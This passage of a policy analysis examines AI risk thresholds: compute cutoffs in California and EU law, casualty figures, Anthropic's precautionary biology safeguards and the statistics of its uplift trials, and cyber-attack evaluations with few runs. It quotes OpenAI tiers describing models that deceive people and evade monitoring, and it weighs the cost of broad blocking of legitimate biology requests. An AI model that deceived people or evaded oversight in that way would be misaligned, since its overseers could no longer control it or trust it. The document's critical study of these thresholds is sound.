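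California's law may still cover the most dangerous models. Nesov observed that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than $10^{26}$ operations. If they did, the law covers them but misses much of the rest of Anthropic's range. That might be tolerable if the other models were far behind, but Kaplan argues that some of them were at the frontier when they came out.

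The rate of improvement shows how quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. Their work suggests that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If a capability needs $10^{26}$ operations today, then after $t$ years it needs

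$$C(t)=\frac{10^{26}}{6^{t}}.$$

| Time from now | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 years | $10^{26}$ |
| 1 year | $1.7\times10^{25}$ |
| 2 years | $2.8\times10^{24}$ |

A capability that today takes just enough training compute to reach California's threshold would drop below it almost at once as efficiency improved. It would stay above the EU's threshold for $\ln 10/\ln 6\approx1.3$ years, or about 15 months, if efficiency improved sixfold a year, and for about 25 months if it improved only threefold. A tenfold lower threshold therefore adds roughly one to two years of coverage, and a legislature could easily take that long to amend a law.

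The calculation treats all capabilities alike, but Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure is an average. The compute needed for the skills that matter to a particular danger could fall more slowly or more quickly. Developers also benefit only from the better methods they know about, so a company that lags behind may need more compute than the calculation implies.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its $10^{26}$ threshold a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. When a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks objected that a $10^{25}$ threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches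 Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

A revenue threshold like California's would address much of that objection, since it spares small companies the heavier duties. It also means that California could lower its compute threshold without adding much burden, because small companies newly covered would mainly have to publish a short report and notify the state of serious incidents. California's compute threshold is currently higher than the EU's, even though its duties are lighter and would be less of a burden on developers whose models turned out to pose little risk.

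By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. This will be the first official chance to reconsider them. The statute requires the department to consider other governments' thresholds, stakeholders' views, and whether a definition is simple, can be checked by outsiders and can be applied before training. These considerations mostly favour compute. None directly concerns how well a definition identifies dangerous models, though the committee expected that the department could recommend criteria based on capability. Others have looked for a different measure, such as pretraining loss, which captures how well a model predicts text.

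### Risk tiers and safety margins under the EU code

European law uses training compute only to determine whether a model falls under the rules for systemic risk. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice then set their own risk tiers and safety margin.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, which the code also covers. OpenAI thinks it can handle that risk better by monitoring models after release. The tiers for loss of control are as follows.

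| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but not at the level of expert humans, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control |

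Before testing, OpenAI sets performance levels that indicate when a model may have reached the next tier. But the tier descriptions contain no scores, and the decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so an outsider with the same test results could not work out the tier from the framework alone.

The safety margin has no stated size either. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower limit on what a model can do. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. If OpenAI applies this precautionary default consistently, it protects against uncertainty at least as well as a numerical margin. How often the default applies depends on how much evidence OpenAI needs to rule a tier out.

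A numerical margin would expose that judgement. Suppose a company thinks that a model able to score 60% on some test belongs in Tier 2. It expects better prompting to add up to ten points to a measured score and new tools to add five more, so it moves models into Tier 2 at 45%. A competitor that also starts from 60% but expects a gain of only five points sets its threshold at 55%. A model that scores 50% is then in Tier 2 at the first company and Tier 1 at the second. Anyone can see that the companies disagree by ten points about future improvement, and later tests could show which was right.

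California's SB 53 leaves even more to developers. Large companies must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but the Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. OpenAI uses the same document to comply with both laws.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 requires developers to consider catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

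To justify the kinds of harm on this list, the committee cited the working group's advice to focus on *marginal risk*, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. That reasoning explains why the law covers help with making a pathogen and excludes information that is already public, but not why the threshold is 50 people.

The bill's history suggests that its thresholds were more a compromise than a calculation. In July 2025, according to the Assembly committee, the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. By September that figure had dropped to 50, while the $1 billion figure stayed the same. Lowering the casualty figure widened the bill, although most of the other amendments over those weeks narrowed it.

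If the two limits represent equally bad outcomes, the change raised the implied value of preventing one death or serious injury from $10 million to $20 million. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at somewhat over $10 million, so the July version was closer to their usual practice, at least for deaths. The two limits need not be equivalent, but without some such comparison there is no obvious reason to pair these numbers.

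The definition also sets only a severity, although a risk threshold needs a probability too. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how likely an event must be before the risk is "material". The definition also does not add up harms across incidents. If criminals used a model's autonomous hacking for 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit.

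The same figures now appear in several places, which makes them look better supported than they are. New York copied its definition of catastrophic risk from California, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). OpenAI's framework also uses the figures, but it mentions "50 fatalities" and omits serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's as worded.

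A rough threshold may be good enough for a law like SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. If the threshold is too low, companies write some unnecessary assessments, and if it is too high, officials miss some information.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill used the same figures, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, to limit when the government could block a model. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise it. Lawmakers chose the figures to decide what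 companies should write about. Using them to decide which models companies could release would make the stakes much higher, and someone would have to specify how probable the harm must be.

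## Biological-weapons thresholds applied as a precaution

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before release, using whatever the tests show. In a well-documented decision in May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### The May 2025 decision

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Its earlier models had all run under Level 2, which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 adds tighter security against theft and *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers to block a narrow range of biological information. A model needed Level 3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

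Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. It applied Level 3 because it "could not rule out the need", and said it might return to Level 2 if further tests were reassuring. The decision followed from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which allowed Level 2 only for models "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. But the decision did not have to rest on the test results alone, because Anthropic had already decided, after releasing its previous model, to apply the new safeguards to the next one whether or not they were required, partly to gain practice with them.

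The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

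The uplift was therefore 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and thought 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The system card attributes both thresholds to Anthropic's threat analysis and gives no calculation.

Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The trial's small size supports that judgement. If the ± figures describe the spread among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. Sonnet 4's is about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below 2.8, which fits Anthropic's decision to leave that model at Level 2. If the ± figures instead describe the uncertainty in each group's average, both intervals are much wider and the trial could not rule out an uplift above 2.8 for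 either model.

The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.86, above the line. With the actual average of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, so no model could have reached 5. Anthropic's alternative sign of significant risk was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached that either, and the trial could only have shown that the risk was acceptable or been inconclusive.

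Other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% indicates a crossing | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Specialist questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

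If meeting one criterion were enough, as it is on the Red List, the first virology task would have put Opus 4 over the threshold. A rule that required it to reach the cutoff on every test would have left it at Level 2, because it scored far below the cutoff on the specialist questions. Anthropic considered the scoring of those questions unreliable. It gave weight to the assessment of biosecurity experts from Deloitte, who questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some areas.

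None of this shows whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic, harmless laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. A study this small could hardly have detected uplift. With four people in each group, even if everyone using Claude succeeded and only one person in the other group did, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

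The pilot does bear on a common reason for reassurance, which is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*. This is practical skill that is hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. There was little other evidence of the pilot's kind. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

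### Three rules for weak evidence

Developers can respond to uncertain results in at least three ways.

- Under a *proof rule*, they add safeguards when the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold.
- Under a *ruling-out rule*, they add safeguards unless the evidence shows that it has not.
- Under a *margin rule*, they add safeguards at a fixed point before the threshold.

The table applies each rule to the threshold of 2.8, with an invented warning level of 2.0 for the margin rule. The intervals for the two Claude models assume that the ± figures describe the spread among participants.

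| Uplift and 95% interval | Proof rule | Ruling-out rule | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4: 2.5 (1.8–3.6) | No action | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |
| Sonnet 4: 1.7 (1.2–2.5) | No action | No action | No action |
| Invented model, large trial: 2.3 (2.2–2.4) | No action | No action | Add safeguards |
| Invented model, small trial: 1.5 (0.7–3.2) | No action | Add safeguards | No action |

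The last two rows show how the ruling-out and margin rules differ. The ruling-out rule depends on how uncertain the result is, so a developer can sometimes avoid safeguards by running a better trial. The margin rule, at least in this simple form, depends on the best estimate and allows for improvements after the test. A proof rule creates the worst incentive, because a developer that tests badly may never find the proof that would require safeguards.

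Google DeepMind's approach is closest to a margin rule. The company sets early-warning levels below its thresholds, so that a model can trigger closer review and preparations before it becomes dangerous. In November 2025 it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends margins of safety, and favors setting "good, not perfect" thresholds over waiting for better data.

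The right size for the margin is hard to determine. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, to allow for further scaling between the model it tested and the dangerous one. A year later, in a list of its own lapses, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It then dropped the figure because nobody could predict abilities precisely enough to justify one.

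Like Anthropic, OpenAI has applied its biology threshold as a precaution. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in July 2025, and GPT-5 in August. In both cases it said that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

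OpenAI's phrase about lacking definitive evidence explains less than Anthropic's "could not rule out", because OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence against much weaker models and did not class those as High. It must have used some lower standard of evidence to distinguish ChatGPT agent from them. The two companies also measure uplift from different baselines. Anthropic compares a model with the tools of 2023, when capable chatbots were already available, so the same model could provide more uplift by OpenAI's measure than by Anthropic's.

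Other developers have followed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 safety report that found several companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

### When acting without proof pays

Whether precaution is worthwhile depends on what it costs and what it prevents. Suppose that safeguards cost $C$, that a catastrophe would cause a loss $L$ and has probability $p$ without them, and that they remove a share $r$ of the expected loss. The expected cost is $pL$ without safeguards and $C+(1-r)pL$ with them. The safeguards therefore pay when

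$$C+(1-r)\,pL<pL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{rL}.$$

With invented figures of $50 million for $C$, one half for $r$ and $10 billion for $L$, the break-even probability is 1%. A developer who was 98% confident that no catastrophe would happen would still be right to act, because the remaining 2% is above the break-even probability.

However, $p$ is the probability of the catastrophe, while Anthropic tested whether the model had crossed a threshold. Let $q$ be the probability that it has crossed and $e$ the probability of catastrophe if it has. If a model below the threshold adds no risk, then $p=qe$. When $e$ is 20%, the safeguards in the example are worthwhile once $q$ exceeds 5%. When $e$ is 2%, $q$ has to exceed 50%. When $e$ is below 1%, they would not be worthwhile even for a model that had certainly crossed. So a developer's inability to rule out a crossing does not by itself justify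 safeguards. The developer also has to judge how likely a crossing is to lead to catastrophe and how bad that catastrophe would be.

### When the inputs are guesses

Reasonable choices for $L$ vary widely. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that Covid-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. The table keeps $C$ at $50 million and $r$ at one half.

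| Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $10 billion (invented) | 1% |
| $200 billion (within OpenAI's definition) | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| $13.8 trillion (output lost to Covid-19) | 0.0007%, or about 1 in 138,000 |

The last figure leaves out the 7–13 million excess deaths that Anthropic also cites, and counting them would lower it further. Nobody can show that a model's contribution to the risk of a pandemic is below one in 138,000. Applying the formula at that level would mean recommending safeguards for almost any model with some knowledge of biology, so it would no longer help to sort models into tiers.

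The probability is equally hard to estimate, and the way assessors combine their guesses can determine whether it exceeds the break-even point, which was 1% in the original example. If one expert puts the probability at 0.01% and another at 4%, the ordinary average is about 2%, above that point. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to proportional differences, is 0.2%, well below it.

Mixing probabilities and costs from different scenarios produces larger errors. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack that costs $1 billion and a 0.01% chance of one that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $1.01 billion. An assessor who multiplies the chance of any attack by the cost of the worst one will get $101 billion, which is a hundred times too high.

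Evidence from real attempts helps only a little in setting a threshold. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This shows that some people try, but a count of detected cases can't establish how many went undetected or how close anyone came to succeeding. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found the biological evidence too thin to support a quantitative threshold.

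Even $r$, which a developer might expect to know, is uncertain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in Anthropic's use of its classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are presumably less likely than the public to misuse a model, so the effect on risk may have been small, but a developer estimating $r$ has to account for times when safeguards are not running. The developer also has to account for rival models, because if a criminal can switch to an equally capable model with no safeguards, protecting one model may prevent very little harm. If $r$ were 5% instead of 50%, the break-even probability in the original example would rise from 1% to 10%.

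Assessors can still use the formula to find out what they disagree about. One may oppose safeguards because an attack seems unlikely, and another because the safeguards seem easy to evade. Only the second should change their mind after seeing the classifiers withstand a serious attempt to evade them.

### From preset tests to an overall argument

Anthropic began to abandon predefined tests in October 2024, before it released Opus 4, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). From then on, the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

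A complete rewrite in February 2026 went further. For future models, Anthropic no longer matches each capability to a safety level with a fixed list of safeguards. Instead, it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and it separates this recommendation from what it promises to do alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the earlier policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

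Anthropic (2026) said when announcing the rewrite that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as its main example. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such a study finishes.

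The February risk report acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about the danger from Opus 4 and its successors. Anthropic does not know how skilled potential attackers are, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and the company's tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The report still calls the models' contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". For the stronger models, that conclusion depends heavily on the safeguards working.

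In practice, Opus 4 became the threshold. Anthropic has since applied Level 3 to every model with similar or greater general capabilities, judging similarity by automated tests. The risk report for Opus 4.6 reuses the 2025 trial of Opus 4. The rule is workable and cautious, but it was never settled whether Opus 4 itself needed Level 3. Anthropic said in 2025 that Level 3 might be temporary, but, as with a Data Deficient species, there was no deadline for resolving the question.

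There is a good case for flexibility. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the average score of human experts on a virology test, 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it, although Anthropic judged that model safe at Level 2. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. If Anthropic had bound itself to the virology test, it would have applied Level 3 one model earlier, whereas relying on the 33 specialist questions would have left Opus 4 at Level 2.

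The drawback is that outsiders can check a score against a threshold much more easily than they can judge the strength of an argument. The 2026 policy says that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment and that third parties should ideally judge their arguments. Yet it requires outside review of a risk report only when a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for a review. A doubtful judgement about biology doesn't trigger a review by itself, and the chief executive and a company officer make the final decision.

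Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that are not apparent from a company's summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different part of the February report, notes that Anthropic based its judgement there primarily on a survey of 16 staff.

The change also divided people who follow the policy closely. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that the old version had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, but that its value had depended on governments turning such policies into regulation. The participant now thought this was extremely unlikely, and that it made sense to rely on transparency instead.

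Anthropic could keep much of the flexibility and still be easier to hold to account. Before testing a model, it could publish the tests and the results that would count as a warning, or give them to an outside reviewer if they are too sensitive. It could still set a result aside, as it did with the specialist questions, but it would have to explain why. Readers could then see whether it discounted alarming results more often than reassuring ones.

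### Decisions on the models of 2026

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns helping people with basic training to produce known weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons, and a model crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists.

By April 2026 Anthropic considered the lower threshold "likely crossed", according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The companion notes, *RSP Evaluations*, report a newer trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The ratio, about 2.5, is almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, when Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out a crossing. The two judgments are consistent, since the trials differed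 and Anthropic had other evidence, but the similar ratios suggest that the uplift ratio was not the deciding factor.

If Anthropic had waited until it thought crossing the threshold was likely, it would have added the safeguards about 11 months later. Nobody knows whether adding them early prevented any harm.

The uncertainty is now about the higher threshold. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above the lower threshold and below the higher one, but applied protections for both. The article argues that gaps in measurement bias such verdicts towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would correct this. Anthropic's extra protections already offset some of this bias, because they did not depend on the verdict.

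Anthropic also judged that the later Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, finds that this conclusion depended mostly on sessions in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Such sessions may be closer to real misuse than a multiple-choice test, but they are slow, and another group of experts might judge the model differently.

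### What false alarms cost biologists

Stronger safeguards also block legitimate work, because a scientist developing a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as someone planning an attack. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company thought Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, so it released the model with almost all biology requests blocked and sent those requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic expected this to frustrate many legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

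In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to people asking about health, education and clinical care. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Exemptions from the classifiers can reduce this burden. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them, not counting those on a separate service for people with US security clearances. Anthropic vets applicants by hand, and in 2025 it offered exemptions only to organisations it had an established relationship with. That probably favours large companies over small university laboratories, whose work may be just as valuable.

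These costs belong in $C$, along with the computing bill. If delayed research raised $C$ from $50 million to $1 billion in the original example, the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 20%. A company may underestimate the cost of a delayed treatment, because patients and researchers bear much of it. It may also underestimate $L$, because most victims of a pandemic would not be its customers or shareholders.

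A developer choosing how much to block should compare each extra restriction with the next best option. Suppose a catastrophe would cause an expected loss of $10 billion without safeguards. A narrow classifier costs $50 million and removes half of that loss, while blocking nearly all biology costs $550 million and removes 60%. Compared with no safeguards, the broad block is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above about 9%. Compared with the narrow classifier, it costs $500 million more and removes another 10 percentage points of the loss, so the probability must be above 50%. If the loss were $10 trillion, that second threshold would fall to 0.05%. Anthropic's broad block on Fable 5 is therefore much easier to defend as a precaution against a pandemic than against a smaller attack.

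## Cyberattack thresholds and the models judged against them in 2026

The largest developers still describe their cyber thresholds in words, although cyberattacks should be the easiest severe risk to quantify. Researchers can let a model attack a simulated computer network and count how often it succeeds, which they could never do with a biological weapon. Even so, some of the most cited test results rest on only 10 runs.

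### What the companies' thresholds say

The table paraphrases the cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected from three companies. A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and an *exploit* is a working method of using a flaw in an attack.

| Company and level | What the model can do | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks or the discovery and use of flaws | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
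| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such systems from a broad instruction | "many", "hardened", "critical", "novel" |
| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "sufficient", "high impact", "severe" |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold | None |

OpenAI's thresholds describe a model's abilities, while DeepMind's threshold requires an assessor to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with the model than they could without generative AI. A model that automates attacks criminals already carry out cheaply could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's.

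"Many" is hard to interpret because some systems matter far more than others. A model that breaks into only three of 20 well-protected systems would still expose most internet users if those three are a leading browser, a phone operating system and a common type of server software. What counts as "hardened" also changes over time. If software makers fix the flaws a model relies on, the model may no longer be able to attack hardened systems, even though it has not changed and many organisations have yet to install the fixes.

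For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires the same protections as for one rated High in biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. If a model is Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". It also objects that High requires automation, even though a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. OpenAI's wording partly covers that case, because it gives automation only as an example of removing a bottleneck.

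Anthropic's earlier policy named sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but deferred setting a threshold and safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the category without setting either.

### Two models in April 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, showed what difference a written threshold makes. Testers had both models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Each run was limited to 100 million *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

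| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's results triggered nothing in it. Besides the simulated attack, those results included findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles and produced five new exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues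 judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High.

Anthropic still tested its models' cyber abilities and could restrict access or add safeguards, but its policy did not say which test results would require it to do so. Outsiders therefore had no prior commitment to check its decisions against.

OpenAI's definition of High contains no completion rate, so GPT-5.5's two successes in 10 could not have clearly crossed it. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless present the model as an example of a threshold that worked, with a condition set in advance and a result that clearly crossed it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had already deployed its first model treated as High in February. The only OpenAI model from that month in the table is GPT-5.3 Codex, which completed no runs. If that was the model, OpenAI was applying its High safeguards before any of its models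 had completed the simulated attack.

The gap between the two April models also looked smaller at the time. AISI's April report listed three completions in 10 runs for Mythos Preview, and the figure of six comes from a later evaluation. The average of 22 steps probably comes from the April evaluation. If it came from the later one, the four runs that weren't completed would have averaged only seven steps, fewer than the much weaker Opus 4.5 managed.

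### What ten runs can show

If a model's true completion rate is $p$ and its runs are independent, the chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of a 95% interval after 10 failures is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.025,\qquad p=1-0.025^{1/10}\approx 0.31.$$

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a true completion rate of up to 31%. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but ten failures are too few to establish that. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts in 60% of such tests, and one that succeeds 20% of the time would do so in 11%.

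To rule out a success rate of 5% or higher with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 failures in a row, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. This is a one-sided test, which checks only whether the rate could be that high. The two-sided interval, which has an upper limit of 31% after 10 failures in 10 runs, requires 72 failures in a row. If one run succeeds, even the one-sided test requires 93 runs in total.

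Ten runs per model are also too few to rank the April models. GPT-5.5 had two completions in ten runs and Mythos Preview had six. If their true rates were equal, eight completions would split at least this unevenly about 17% of the time, well above the usual 5% limit for a significant difference. With 20 runs each and the same proportions, the figure would have been about 2%. Mythos Preview's two results, three and six completions, could also easily differ by chance (37%), so they are weak evidence that its performance had improved.

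Repeating the same test reduces only some of the uncertainty. Every run uses the same network and entry point, so a model could succeed 59 times out of 59 and then fail on a network with a different layout. One run on each of 10 different networks would probably reveal more about real attacks than 100 runs on one network.

### The floor proposed by Anterola and colleagues

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum threshold for all companies. Individual companies could still set stricter thresholds. A model would need enhanced safeguards once its rate of full completions on the simulated network was "distinguishable from zero". Testers would fix the number of runs, the software set-up and the budget of 100 million tokens in advance.

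The proposal contains a safeguard against the decision "turning on a single noisy draw". The lower end of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a standard confidence interval for a success rate, has to be above zero. But one success is always enough to put it there. After one success in $n$ runs, the lower end $L$ is the rate at which at least one success would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$1-(1-L)^n=0.025,\qquad L=1-0.975^{1/n}.$$

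With one success in $n$ runs, the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero however large $n$ is. One success in 10 runs gives a lower end of 0.25%, and one in 1,000 gives 0.0025%. With no successes, it is exactly zero. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", and the confidence bound adds no protection against a chance result, because a model whose true success rate is zero cannot succeed even once.

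In practice, the strictness of the rule depends on the number of runs. The table shows how likely a model is to trigger it.

| True completion rate | 10 runs | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

Anterola and colleagues prefer zero to a rate such as 5% because a company would have to defend any specific rate. But choosing the number of runs has much the same effect as choosing a rate, and is easier to overlook. With 10 runs, a company will miss a model with a 5% rate more often than not, while with 59 it will nearly always catch it. Fixing the number in advance prevents a company from stopping when the results suit it, but the company could still choose a small number from the start, so the proposal needs a minimum number of runs.

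To guard against chance results, a rule would have to require the lower end of the interval to exceed some positive rate. If that rate were 5%, a model would need three successes in 10 runs. GPT-5.5's two would not have been enough, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would fall short 68% of the time. The rule would therefore be too weak if missing a dangerous model is the worse error.

A ruling-out rule, like the one Anthropic used for biology, would instead require safeguards unless the tests ruled out a success rate as high as 5%. A developer could avoid them only if the model failed 59 runs in a row, or succeeded very few times in a longer series. Fifty-nine runs would use up to 5.9 billion tokens and cost up to $59,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million, which is not especially expensive.

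A single success can also mislead for reasons that no confidence interval accounts for. The test software may record a completion that did not happen, or the model may exploit a flaw in the simulation that a real network would not have. Testers can check for both by reading the log of the run.

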